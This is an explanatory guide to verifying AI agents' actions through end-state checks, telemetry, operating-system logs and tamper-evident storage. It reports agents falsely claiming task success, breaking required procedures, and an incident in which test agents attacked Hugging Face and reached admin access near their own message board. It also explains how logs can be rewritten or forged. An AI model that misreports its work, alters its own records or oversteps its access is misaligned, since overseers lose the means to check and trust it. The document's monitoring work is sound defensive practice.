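Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied ordinary benchmark tasks, without deliberately broken tools. Advani uses the term *false success* for cases where the agent reports that it has completed the task but the end state shows it has not. Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service conversations in which software compares the final state with the one the task required. The agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the last message, counting phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" as claims of success.

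| Type of service | Failed runs | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

As with incomplete reviews, it would be more useful to a customer to know what share of all confident final messages are false. The counts of 616 false successes and 8,146 actual successes give a rough lower limit of about 7%. This assumes that every successful run ended with an equally confident message. If some ended more cautiously, the share would be higher.

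Some of the 616 messages may describe the agent's actions truthfully. An agent might issue a refund, report it accurately, and still fail because it didn't close a ticket. The word patterns can't distinguish this case from an invented refund, but a person can by checking the database for only the action the message names.

The telecom result stands out, perhaps because the simulated customer in those tasks can also act on the system and check its condition, such as whether a phone now works. Advani suggests that this independent check suppresses false success. The explanation is sensible, but telecom was the only one of the three services with this feature, and its tasks differ in other ways too.

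Advani also analysed coding agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. These agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so counting their reports doesn't require interpreting prose. Of 1,879 failed runs with an entry, 1,425 (75.8%) had "success". The models were old, such as GPT-4o, and the figure leaves out two agent designs that wrote "success" every time they finished. Often the agent read information from the apps, changed nothing, and then reported completion. Searching the log for at least one call that writes data is therefore a fast check for any task that should change something. If there is no such call, the report of success is false.

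Having another model read the transcript was a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani tested five models as judges on tau2-bench, using five kinds of prompt, and scored them by how well they ranked false successes above real ones. On that scale 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no judge exceeded 0.65. Confident closing language raised the judges' completion scores whether or not the task had succeeded. A simple statistical program that counts words and short phrases reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, but it needs labeled examples of the same kind of work and doesn't check the database either. Advani recommends using such programs to choose which runs to examine first, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

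### When the log looks complete and the database is wrong

ThinkingBox compares signs of completion with end states on a larger scale. Li and colleagues wrote 507 workflows for five fictional companies, including a shop, a hotel group and an insurer, and ran each workflow 20 times per model. After every run, software compared the company's database with the required result, and any wrong, missing or extra change counted as a failure.

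They then counted how many of the 79,853 failed runs by 12 models would have looked finished to someone without access to the database.

| What an observer could see in a failed run | Runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ended the conversation normally | 67,763 | 84.9% |
| It had also called a tool that changes records | 64,586 | 80.9% |
| In addition, the last tool reply contained no explicit error | 53,697 | 67.2% |

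The 12 models completed 121,680 runs, so 41,827 succeeded. Even if every successful run met all three conditions in the table, 56% of the runs that met them would still be failures. The share should be lower for a good model, since the pool includes some weak ones. A normal ending also isn't necessarily a claim of success, since an agent can end normally after refusing part of a request. Still, a monitoring screen that showed a green tick under these three conditions would be wrong more often than right on these runs.

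Among the failed runs, 77.6% had a wrong value, 43.3% had an unwanted extra change, and 25.4% lacked a required change. A run could have more than one of these errors. People tend to check whether the change they asked for was made, which would miss any extra changes. A shop that asks an agent to refund one order should also count the refunds issued during the session.

One success is also poor evidence that the same job will succeed next time. Claude Opus 5 completed 241 of the 507 workflows on all 20 attempts, 160 on only some, and 106 on none. Qwen3.8-27B completed 415 on only some attempts. An operator who tests a workflow once and then stops checking could easily have seen one of its successful runs.

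### When an end-state check is better than a log check

In one of the insurance workflows, a customer asked for more time to pay a bill. The agent verified her identity, saw that she had already received two extensions in the past year, granted a third and reported it accurately. Every tool succeeded, but her type of account allowed only two extensions, so the run failed the database check. Searching the log for errors or comparing it with the agent's report would not have revealed the problem.

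The main advantage of an end-state check is that it doesn't depend on the agent's account, on the tool's reply, or on whether the harness shortened that reply. It also accepts any route to the right result. If an agent makes three failed calls and then one that works, a log check that counts errors would penalise it for the failures even though it recovered. For a task with a definite result that someone can look up, such as a payment or a change to a file, the end state is better evidence than a long log and usually takes less time to inspect.

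Checking what an agent changed requires a record of how things were before the run. If the correct address was already in the database, finding it there afterwards doesn't show that the agent did anything. Before the run, the user can note the latest commit, copy the relevant rows or list the files with their sizes. On a shared system, it also helps to check soon after the agent finishes, before other people change the same records. Some effects should be checked again later, because an email can appear in the Sent folder and bounce ten minutes afterwards.

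A mismatch isn't always the agent's fault. Li and colleagues excluded tasks with more than one defensible result, which are common in real work, so that software could compare each run with a single correct database. In one failed run, a customer asked about a missing parcel, received the right information and replied that this solved the problem. The run failed because the agent didn't change the support ticket from "open" to "hold", as company policy required. The omission was real but much smaller than a false refund, and a result of "failed" doesn't distinguish the two.

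### What an end-state check misses

An end-state check covers only what someone decided to inspect. If it compares only the orders table, it won't detect that the agent emailed the customer list to a supplier, left a password in a temporary file or started a paid server with another company. Leth gives a harmless example from software tests. An added safety check made one operation in a food diary 22 times slower, but nearly every test still passed because the tests checked only whether results were correct. Leth noticed the slowdown only because one test happened to have a time limit.

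Reading does not change the end state, so Smyth and colleagues had to measure it from transcripts. For a task that is mainly reading, the log is better evidence than the end state.

An agent can also reach the right result by breaking a procedure. Suppose the insurance agent had granted a permitted extension to the real customer without first verifying her identity. If the database doesn't record identity checks, it would look the same as after a proper run, but skipping the check could let an impostor get an extension next time. Advani cites a study of such "corrupt successes" by Cao and colleagues, which found that in 27% to 78% of the runs scored as successful on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark, the agent had broken a procedure. To find these cases, a reader needs to see the order of the calls, for example whether the identity check came before the extension.

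An agent can reach the correct end state and still report it falsely. On 477 of ThinkingBox's 507 workflows, the final message doesn't affect the score. An agent could issue the right refund, tell the customer that the shop had refused it, and still pass. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and accept it because having a model judge every message would make the scores less consistent. The other 30 workflows also check the message because the task depends on it, for example to make sure that it doesn't reveal confidential information about a hotel.

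Before the run, a user can write down what should change and what must stay the same, as Leth now does with the meaning of "done". Afterwards, they can compare the end state with that list, then search the log for actions the end state can't show: messages sent, data read, calls to outside services and any step that had to come first. This takes a minute for a changed address. For a batch of 500 refunds, a script can compare the totals and the list of affected orders, and a person can open the few that don't match.

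## Choosing where to record what an agent does

You can find sent messages or data reads in a log only if the log includes them, and that depends on choices someone made before the run. Claude Code saves a transcript on the user's machine by default, but it sends operators telemetry only if someone turns it on. Even then, the telemetry leaves out commands, file paths and output unless the operator enables those separately.

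### Four places to observe a tool call

A tool call passes through several programs between the model and its effect, and an operator can record it at four points.

| Place | What it captures | What it leaves out | Main cost | Identifier for joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic to the model | The call as the model wrote it and the result the harness sent back | Everything that happened on the machine in between | A proxy that decrypts the traffic | Tool call id |
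| Harness transcript and telemetry | The call, the permission decision, the duration and whether the tool reported success | How the operating system carried out a command, and programs the harness starts for itself | Little setup, but the contents need protecting | Tool call id, session id, prompt id |
| Operating system | Programs that started, with their command lines, and optionally files and connections | The user's request, and anything that happened on another computer | Recording software on every machine, and many unrelated events | Process id, parent process id and time |
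| Service acted on | The change the service accepted, such as a commit or a payment | The request behind the change, and often whether a person or an agent made it | Access to the service's log, and ideally a separate account for the agent | Commit, message or transaction id |

A *proxy* is a program that relays traffic between the harness and the model's provider and can copy what passes through. Its record contains the text sent to the model, so it can show whether a particular line of a long tool result reached the model. But a proxy is hard to keep working. Holmwood notes that some programs accept only particular encryption certificates, protocols vary, and frequent harness updates can break the setup.

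The service's log is usually the best evidence that a change happened, because neither the model nor the harness writes it. It is weaker evidence of who made the change. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) analyses security incidents involving coding agents and developers' credentials. One of the four recurring failures it lists is missing attribution, meaning that services can't distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person it works for. It cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers (programs that offer agents extra tools through a common protocol), which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. If an agent uses a developer's token, the service logs both the agent's and the developer's actions under the developer's name. Giving the agent its own account fixes much of this, but it has to be done before the run.

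### One command in three records

In August 2026 Holmwood ran Claude Code on Windows with three recorders going at once: a proxy on the network traffic, a receiver for the harness's telemetry, and Windows' own log of programs starting and stopping. In the normal run, the prompt asked the agent to write a short marker text to a file. The agent did so, and the marker turned up in all three records. The command around it was different each time (shortened here):

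| Record | Command |
|---|---|
| Network and telemetry | `cmd /c echo MARKER > d0_marker.txt` |
| First program started, PowerShell | The same command in the middle of the harness's longer script |
| Second program started, `cmd.exe` | `cmd.exe /c echo MARKER` |

The last command has no file name because PowerShell itself handled the part after the `>`. An investigator who searched the `cmd.exe` events for `d0_marker.txt` would find nothing, although the file was on the disk. The telemetry has the file name but not the harness's script around the command.

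The value missing from the telemetry hardly mattered in the run with a placeholder for the computer's name. But if an agent runs `rm -r "$BUILD_DIR"`, the harness's record contains the variable's name and not its value, which determines which folder was deleted. The operating system's record of the `rm` process would have the real path.

Claude Code also started programs that no tool call had requested. In one run it started 26, including many Git commands, queries to the Windows registry and a search for other editors and agents on the machine. They appeared in neither the telemetry nor the network traffic. Holmwood had used a clean virtual machine, which ruled out user add-ons, and traced the programs to the harness through their parent processes. They were not the agent's decisions, but an operator who wants a record of everything the software did can't get it from tool telemetry.

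Holmwood also connected an outside tool that did nothing except report success. The telemetry recorded a successful call, but the operating system recorded no matching program. So for an outside tool, the success flag in the harness's telemetry only repeats what the tool reported.

The operating system's record also has major drawbacks. A session with a single tool call produced about 900 process events, most of them unrelated to the agent, even without recording file reads. Process events also can't show when the harness itself opens a file, because no new program starts. The transcript is better evidence than a process log of whether the agent read a particular file.

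Holmwood's publisher has an interest in endpoint security, the business of protecting individual computers, and Holmwood concludes from the test that operators need endpoint records. The reproduced commands support the narrower finding that the logged command wasn't the full command. They don't show how often the difference matters, because Holmwood wrote the prompts to expose it and tested one harness on one operating system.

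### Matching an operating-system event to a call

The network traffic and the telemetry contain the same tool call id, so they are easy to join. Windows has no concept of a tool call, so its records can't be joined this way. Holmwood got around this by putting a unique marker in each command, which works in a test but not in ordinary use, where the model writes the commands.

The usual substitutes are timing and process ancestry. In the normal run, the telemetry recorded the result at 03:40:23.642 and a duration of 373 milliseconds, so the call began at about 03:40:23.269. PowerShell started at 03:40:23.284 and `cmd.exe` at 03:40:23.534, both between the start of the call and its result. The `cmd.exe` event also listed its parent as process 5600, which was PowerShell. The timing and ancestry together make the match fairly secure.

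Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* recommends joining the records by time and computer in much the same way. Elastic sells software for storing and searching such records. The method works less well when several subagents run commands on one machine at once, because the commands overlap in time and may share a parent process.

Delayed actions are even harder to trace. Suppose an agent writes a script at 4 p.m. and schedules it for 3 a.m. When the script runs, the agent's session has been over for hours and the script's parent is the operating system's scheduler, so neither timing nor process ancestry connects it to the tool call.

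Two research tools try to make the connection automatically. Both use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) combines traffic to the model with system events, without changing the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods fail on delayed actions and on actions that cross from one program to an unrelated one. Its tool labels each exchange with the model and passes the label on to the programs, files and connections that follow from the exchange. In the example, the script file would keep the label until the scheduler ran the script.

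Bao and colleagues measured an average overhead below 8%, and in case studies they traced delayed attacks to the exchange that caused them. That overhead seems worthwhile for an agent that can schedule jobs or leave services running, but time and ancestry are probably enough for one that edits files in a temporary sandbox.

### OpenTelemetry, spans and trace identifiers

Claude Code and Codex both export telemetry through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending records from running software to a monitoring system. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* describes the three kinds of data that Claude Code can export. *Metrics* are running totals, such as tokens used. *Log events* each record one thing that happened, such as a tool returning a result. *Traces* connect the operations that followed from one request.

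A trace consists of *spans*. Each span covers one operation and has a start time, a duration, an id of its own, the id of its parent span and a trace id that the whole trace shares. With invented times, the trace of one short request in Claude Code might look like this:

```text
interaction                      47.0 s
├── llm_request                   3.1 s
├── tool (Bash)                  41.4 s
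│   ├── blocked_on_user          41.0 s
│   └── execution                 0.4 s
└── llm_request                   2.5 s
```

The user took 41 seconds to approve the command, which then ran for 0.4 seconds. Without separate spans for the approval and the run, a reader might think the command was slow. A team could also use the approval times to count the prompts people answered within a second or two, since such quick answers would be a sign that nobody was reading them.

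If the agent starts a subagent, the subagent's spans nest under the call that started it. The trace can therefore contain tool calls that the main agent never received, which helps with checking the subagent's claims when the main agent's report depends on them.

Other programs can join a trace if they receive its id. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes the id to shell commands in the `TRACEPARENT` variable and sends it with web requests to MCP servers. A company that runs its own customer database could have the database's MCP server record the id next to each change. Someone could then go from an altered address to the tool call that changed it without comparing times. The receiving program must be set up to use the id, or it adds nothing to the trace. Claude Code also doesn't pass on its export settings, so a script that emits its own spans needs separate settings for where to send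 them.

OpenTelemetry also publishes *conventions*, or common field names, so that records from different harnesses can go into one database. As of April 2026, in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the record for running a tool is a span named `execute_tool` plus the tool's name. The conventions recommend including the tool's name and the call id, but the arguments and the result are "opt-in", with a warning that both may be sensitive. The result field is for successful calls, while a failed call gets an error type, such as `timeout`. The conventions don't require either field to include the full error message, which is often the most informative part of a failure.

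OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's id and version and for the conversation. These fields identify the software that ran. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that an auditor also wants to know who authorised the agent to act and under what limits, and that the conventions have no field for this. An operator who needs this information has to add fields.

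The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's field list, *Gen AI*, now marks the fields as moved to a separate project. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and reports that the new project had no official release by 21 August. Field names may still change, so a saved search should list the versions it works with. Claude Code's spans include the call id under both `tool_use_id` and the shared name `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, which should make a later change easier to handle.

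### What Claude Code leaves out by default

Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference for Claude Code's telemetry, lists what the harness exports and which settings make it export more. Turning on telemetry alone gives an operator names, times, sizes and outcomes, but hardly any content.

| Content | Without further settings | Setting that adds it | Where it is cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Length only | `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | No separate limit listed |
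| Agent's messages | Length only | `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | 60 KB |
| Tool arguments | Size only | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | 512 characters per value, about 4,000 in total |
| Tool output | Size only | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT`, with tracing on | 60 KB |
| Whole requests to the model and its replies | Nothing | `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | 60 KB, or no cut if saved as files |

The row for tool arguments matters most to someone checking an agent's actions. With the default settings, the log can show that the agent ran Bash for 0.4 seconds and succeeded, but not whether the command listed a folder or deleted it. The log also replaces the names of tools from user-added MCP servers with the generic `mcp_tool`. These records are enough to count calls and track costs, but not to check most claims in a final report.

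The 512-character limit applies to each value separately. Suppose an agent sends a 2,000-character email through an MCP server and promises a refund in the last paragraph. The log keeps the recipient's address, which is short, but cuts off most of the message, including the promise. For shell commands, a second field, `full_command`, contains the complete text. Searching that field for part of a long command is more reliable than searching `tool_input`, where that part may be missing.

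In every configuration, the `tool_result` event records only the size of a tool's output. A size of 48,000 bytes shows that a test run printed a lot, but not whether any test failed. To get the output itself, an operator has to turn on tracing, which Anthropic still labels as beta, or export the full requests to the model, which include earlier tool results. The 48,000-character test log described earlier would fit under the 60 KB limit in a trace.

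The 60 KB limit causes more trouble for whole requests, because each one includes the entire conversation so far. A long session soon exceeds the limit, and every later request is cut short in the telemetry. Saving the requests as files avoids this truncation, but Claude's extended reasoning is missing either way.

Some details of the events can mislead a reader who doesn't know about them:

- A call that the user or a rule rejected produces a `tool_decision` event but no `tool_result`. A search of results alone misses everything the agent tried and wasn't allowed to do.
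- The decision's source can be `config`, which covers permission rules, the current permission mode and approvals from earlier in the session. It means that nobody answered a prompt for this particular call, but not which rule let it through.
- If a hook rewrites the arguments while deciding on permission, the two events can contain different arguments. Comparing them is a cheap way to find such changes.
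- The event counter restarts when the program restarts. Niemi suggests using it to reconstruct a session in order, but in a resumed session a later event can have a lower number. Anthropic recommends sorting by time first.

Claude Code can also lose records, because it sends log events in batches, every five seconds by default, and the unsent batch disappears if something kills the process. Investigators often want the events from the last few seconds before a crash. An operator can shorten the interval to one second, which makes network requests more frequent.

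### Other harnesses

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work, part of the Claude desktop app. Its telemetry resembles Claude Code's but is harder to join to other records, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Cowork.

| | Claude Code | Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Who turns on the export | The user or an administrator | An administrator |
| Prompts and arguments | Off until enabled | Off until enabled |
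| Long arguments | 512 characters per value, about 4,000 in total | The same |
| Tool output | Size in `tool_result` events, content in traces or exported requests if enabled | Size only |
| Tool call id | Included | Absent from the list of fields |

Without a call id, someone matching a Cowork event to another record has to rely on the prompt's id, the tool's name and the time. If the agent called the same tool three times in a second, those details may not be enough to tell the calls apart.

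Niemi writes that Cowork exports prompts and tool details by default, but according to Anthropic's page, it exports only metadata until an administrator enables more. The two may describe different versions. An administrator can check which description applies by starting a new session, asking Cowork to open a harmless file with an unusual name, and searching the collected records for that name. The same test shows whether any records arrive at all. Cowork exports them from inside a restricted environment, and if the collecting server isn't on the list of permitted addresses, they are lost without an error.

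Holmwood notes that operators can configure Codex's export through environment variables or a configuration file, as in Claude Code. The two exports may still have different fields or defaults, so a company that uses both tools should run the same command in each and compare the records before writing a search that covers both.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a type of agent whose gateway writes every tool call, with its arguments, to a file on disk. This file gives an investigator much more information than Claude Code's default events, but it also contains any passwords that were in the arguments.

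### A minimal record for one tool call

A useful record needs fewer fields than most harnesses export, but some of the necessary ones are missing from the usual exports. For an agent that changes a customer's address in a company database, a record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end time, in UTC | 14:02:07.310 to 14:02:07.684 | When did it happen, and which other events fall in that interval? |
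| Session and prompt ids | `s-88`, `p-4` | Which request led to this call? |
| Agent and parent agent ids | `sub-2`, started by `main` | Did the main agent make the call, or a subagent? |
| Tool call id | `toolu_31` | Which entry in the transcript is this? |
| Tool and server | `update_customer` on `crm` | What kind of action was it? |
| Arguments from the model | Customer 5521, "14 Mill Lane" | What did the model ask for? |
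| Arguments as executed | The same | Did a hook, script or variable change the request? |
| Permission decision and source | Accepted, by a person, once | Who or what allowed it? |
| Person and account | J. Doe, through `crm-agent` | On whose behalf did the agent act, and with which access? |
| Outcome | Success, one row changed | What did the tool report? |
| Result, with a note of any cut | "Updated 1 record", complete | What came back, and could the model have read all of it? |
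| Id of the effect | Database revision 90417 | Where can someone check the change? |
| Harness and model versions | As installed that day | Which known faults might apply? |

Claude Code supplies most of these fields when tool details and tracing are enabled. It doesn't reliably supply the arguments as executed, because it logs the command the model wrote. An operator who needs a shell command as executed has to get it from the operating system.

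Logs often also lack the id of the effect, which is the quickest way to get from the log to the end state. Since version 2.1.269, Claude Code with tool details on includes the commit's id in the event for a successful Git commit, and a reader can look up that id on the server. For other services, the id is sometimes in the tool's result, such as the message number that a mail service returns. It is worth designing a company's own tools to always return an id.

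The log should record the person and the account in separate fields. When an application serves many customers through one deployment, the harness's standard identity fields describe the application's own credentials. Anthropic recommends attaching the customer's id to each request so that the log doesn't attribute every customer's requests to one account. Even with the id, the log doesn't show whether the customer was entitled to make the request.

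A team that finds thirteen fields too many could start with five: the time, the call id, the full arguments, the outcome and the id of the effect. If the transcript still exists, the team can use the call id to look up most of the other eight there.

### Storage for a team of twenty

Saving storage space is a common reason for recording less, and the space needed is easy to estimate. *Soei* (2026), which presents a system for keeping records of coding agents, reports that one developer's transcripts from 45 sessions over five months took up 76.1 MB, or about 1.7 MB per session. The system reduced them to 15.2 MB by keeping 42,398 structured events in place of the raw text.

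That developer ran only about nine sessions a month. Suppose a team of 20 runs five sessions per person on each of 21 working days, with 60 tool calls per session. That makes 2,100 sessions and 126,000 calls a month. Suppose each telemetry or process event takes 1 KB and each tool call produces three telemetry events, one each for the permission decision, the result and the request to the model.

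| What the team stores | Calculation | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry events without content | 126,000 calls × 3 events × 1 KB | 0.4 GB |
| Structured events like Soei's | 2,100 sessions × 0.34 MB | 0.7 GB |
| Full transcripts | 2,100 sessions × 1.7 MB | 3.6 GB |
| Every request to the model in full | 2,100 sessions × 23.2 MB | 49 GB |
| All process events | 2,100 sessions × 0.9 MB, or up to 60 times that | 1.9 to 113 GB |

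The requests take up so much space because each contains the whole conversation. Say the instructions and tool definitions come to 80 KB and every call adds 10 KB. The first request is 80 KB, the second 90 KB, and the 61st, which produces the final report, 680 KB. Together they come to

61 × 80 KB + 10 KB × (0 + 1 + … + 60) = 4,880 KB + 18,300 KB = 23,180 KB

or 23.2 MB. Storing each part of the conversation once would take 680 KB, about a thirty-fourth as much. The total grows roughly with the square of the session's length, so a session twice as long needs nearly four times the space. (Compaction would reduce this.)

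The range for process events is wide because Holmwood's figure of 900 comes from sessions with one call each. A longer session would add few events if most of those 900 came from starting the harness and from other programs on the machine, but the total would be 60 times higher if each call brought another 900. A team can find out which is closer by recording one ordinary session. Keeping only events from the harness's descendant processes should remove most of the volume, because in the run where Holmwood listed program starts, fewer than 30 belonged to the harness and its tool call. But that filter would also remove the script that the scheduler runs at 3 a.m.

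At an assumed price of $2 per gigabyte per month, this team would pay about $7 a month to store one month of transcripts and about $97 a month to store one month of complete requests. *Soei* concludes from its measurements that overhead is not a reason to avoid keeping a durable history at this scale. That seems right for transcripts and structured events, even for a team far busier than one developer, but it doesn't extend to unfiltered process events or complete copies of every request.

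### Full capture against privacy and leaked secrets

A more serious objection to recording everything is that the records may contain passwords and keys. In the transcripts behind *Soei*, 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions contained text that looked like a password or key. Many of these may have been harmless, because only 208 were high-confidence matches. Those 208 came from five real tokens, which each appeared about 42 times on average.

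Of the 1,326 suspicious records, 654 were messages from the agent, 628 were tool arguments, and only 44 were prompts from the developer. A company that logged arguments and replies but not prompts would therefore have kept 97% of them. Tool arguments are the hardest case because they are the most useful field for establishing what an agent did, but they also made up nearly half of the suspicious records.

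Tool output has the same problem. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, which are add-on packages that give agents new abilities. In 437 skills with security flaws, 73.5% of the flaws exposed information through channels such as console logs, debugging messages and replies from web services. A developer who prints an access token while debugging may expect the text to disappear when the window closes. When an agent runs the same code, the text becomes a tool result, which the harness can send to the model and store in the transcript.

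The agent can then leak the secret again. In one kind of test in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, a user asks the agent to read its recent gateway log and list the tool calls with their arguments, a reasonable request from someone checking the agent's work. The agent reads the unredacted file and repeats the stored credentials in its reply. This is one reason an agent shouldn't have access to the folder that holds its logs.

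Turning telemetry off avoids copying secrets to a central system that more people can search, but it doesn't remove them from ordinary transcripts, where the secrets in *Soei* were. Avoiding the copy still helps, particularly with prompts, in which employees may mention their health or complain about a colleague. Claude Code's events also include the user's email address when available, so even a log without content shows who was working and when.

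OpenTelemetry gives storage cost, regulation and the need for different access rules as reasons not to record content by default. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting only a reference to it in the telemetry. Many people can then search the names, times and outcomes, while a few can open the arguments and output when they need to. This suits most companies better than recording everything in one place or recording nothing, though they have to run two systems and keep the references working for months.

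A team should remove secrets before anything reaches either store. Anthropic advises filtering sensitive fields in the monitoring system, but by then they have already left the developer's machine. Soei filters before it saves anything, and its stored events had no matches, but a filter that looks for known patterns can't find a password that resembles an ordinary word. A team can test its own filter by putting a fake key in a harmless session and searching every store for it. If a real key turns up, the team needs to replace the key as well as delete the log entry.

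Filtering can also destroy evidence. If the filter replaces every key with `[REDACTED]`, nobody can tell afterwards whether the agent used the test database's key or the live one's. Replacing each key with its own fixed label, such as `KEY-1` or `KEY-2`, keeps that distinction without storing the keys.

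## Protecting and keeping the record

A log with every useful field can still mislead if someone changes it afterwards or if the program that wrote it recorded the action incorrectly. It can also be lost before anyone needs it.

### Why it matters who wrote the record

An agent's shell commands normally run with the user's own permissions, so an agent in Claude Code can change the stored transcript of its own actions unless a sandbox prevents it. It can also damage the transcript by accident, for example by running a clean-up command that deletes too much.

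Roughly 7% of about 1,300 agent transcripts recorded some tool calls that differed from the ones that ran, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In every detected case, this happened on a small scale. The transcripts came from an incident in July in which OpenAI's test agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research and published it in August.

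A record from outside the process helps because it fails for different reasons. Suppose the harness misrecords one refund in 1,000 and the payment service also misrecords one in 1,000, from unrelated faults. Both records will be wrong about the same refund roughly once in a million refunds. If the second record is instead the harness's own telemetry, a single fault can put the same wrong entry in both, so both could be wrong as often as once in 1,000 refunds. Telemetry therefore only weakly confirms a transcript from the same harness when the two agree.

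METR used an outside record to estimate how much its transcripts were missing. The agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and OpenAI supplied a copy of the board. METR drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the tool call that wrote each one. It found the call for 93 messages, and for another six it could identify only the agent that probably wrote them. Container resets and early cut-offs had removed pieces of many transcripts, and nobody could have measured that loss from the transcripts alone. An earlier selection of about 285 transcripts had also looked substantial, but it contained only about 30% of the activity.

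An outside record stops being independent once the agent can write to it. The copy of the board dated from 20 July, and by 19 July agents had administrator access to a cluster running the software that hosted the board. METR saw no agent succeed in deleting a message but couldn't rule out that one had.

### Storage the agent can only add to

The cheapest defence is to send each entry to another machine immediately, through an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. Many cloud storage services can also lock a file until a set date. The team of twenty in the earlier estimate produced 3.6 GB of transcripts a month, so storage is a minor expense. Most of the work is keeping the accounts separate. The agent must not have credentials for managing the store, and neither should the developer whose machine it runs on.

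This arrangement proves that an entry hasn't changed since it arrived, as long as the store's administrator is honest. It can't prove anything about what happened before then, so if a faulty harness sends a false entry, the store will preserve that too.

Entries can also fail to arrive. If they are numbered, a jump from 42 to 45 shows that two are missing. Writing a "still running" entry every minute makes longer interruptions in logging visible. If those entries stop at 02:10 but the company's database shows changes by the agent until 02:40, half an hour of work is missing from the log. An operator can test the lock by trying to delete a dummy entry from inside an agent session.

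### Times that someone else can confirm

The transcripts that METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. METR spent part of its six days at OpenAI estimating them, and later had to revise the estimates. It looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running the `date` command, and spaced the messages between those moments evenly.

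Suppose an agent saw the clock at 14:00 and again at 14:10, with 20 steps in between. If the steps were evenly spaced, the fifth would have ended at 14:02:30. But if the third step was a program that ran for eight minutes and the other 19 took about six seconds each, the fifth ended at about 14:08:25.

METR tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to come in clusters, so the test mostly covered stretches where times are easy to estimate. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, and METR expects that some others may also be off by hours.

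An error of 12 seconds matters a great deal when deciding which of two agents acted first, though hardly at all when working out which day an attack began. Errors of that size would make it hopeless to match a tool call to a process event, as Holmwood did, because the two were milliseconds apart.

Recording the time takes almost no effort. Each entry needs a time in UTC, from a clock that the machine regularly synchronises with a time server. The store should also add the time the entry arrived, because an agent with administrator rights can change the machine's clock but not the store's. The arrival time shows only the latest time an event could have happened. An entry that arrived at 14:05 can't be a genuine record of something that happened at 14:20, but a program may have held it back for hours. For disputes between companies, an outside timestamping service can sign a fingerprint of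 the log together with the time. The signature proves that the log existed by then, but not when the actions in it took place.

### A hash chain with three entries

Outsiders still have to trust whoever runs locked storage, but a hash chain lets them check for themselves whether anyone has altered the log.

A *hash* is a fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from some data. The usual method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number, and changing one character of the data produces a completely different one. In a chain, the program computes each new fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

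Hₙ = SHA-256(Hₙ₋₁ followed by entry n)

SHA-256 is tedious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy method with the same structure. Each refund becomes one number, its order number followed by its dollar amount. To get each fingerprint, the program multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the refund's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. For the first refund, the previous fingerprint is 0.

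| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 101, $20 | 7 × 0 + 10120 = 10120 | 150 |
| 2 | Order 102, $85 | 7 × 150 + 10285 = 11335 | 368 |
| 3 | Order 103, $50 | 7 × 368 + 10350 = 12926 | 962 |

Suppose someone edits entry 2 to make the $85 refund look like $35. An auditor can detect the edit by recalculating 7 × 150 + 10235 = 11285, which leaves a remainder of 318, while the log has 368.

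The forger can replace 368 with 318. The auditor's next calculation is then 7 × 318 + 10350 = 12576, which leaves 612, but the log has 962. So the forger also replaces 962 with 612. The whole chain is now consistent, so nothing inside it reveals the change.

Only someone who kept the original final fingerprint, 962, out of the forger's reach will notice the forgery. The same is true if the forger removes entry 3, because the first two entries form a valid chain ending in 368. An operator therefore needs to send the latest fingerprint to someone else, such as an auditor or a customer, at regular intervals. If a copy goes out every hour, a forger can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries. Someone also has to recalculate the fingerprints from time to time, because the chain reveals tampering only when it is checked.

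The toy method is easy to cheat. A refund of $82 on order 112 gives the number 11282, which is 10285 + 997, so it has the same fingerprint as the real entry 2. There is no publicly known practical way to find such a substitute for SHA-256.

Developers who use Git already use a hash chain, because Git computes each commit's id from the commit's contents and the previous commit's id. Anyone who saves the latest id can later check whether the earlier history has changed.

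A chain can't correct a bad entry. If the payment service sent $85 and the harness logged $35, the program would compute 318 and 612 from the start, and every later check would pass. A chain also can't show that the harness logged every refund.

Checking an entry in a long chain means recalculating much of the chain. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a system that records an agent's tool calls from a separate program, instead arranges its records in a tree, combining their fingerprints in pairs until one remains. The team of twenty made 126,000 calls a month, and confirming that one of them is in the tree takes about 17 other fingerprints, or 544 bytes.

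### Receipts, and who signs them

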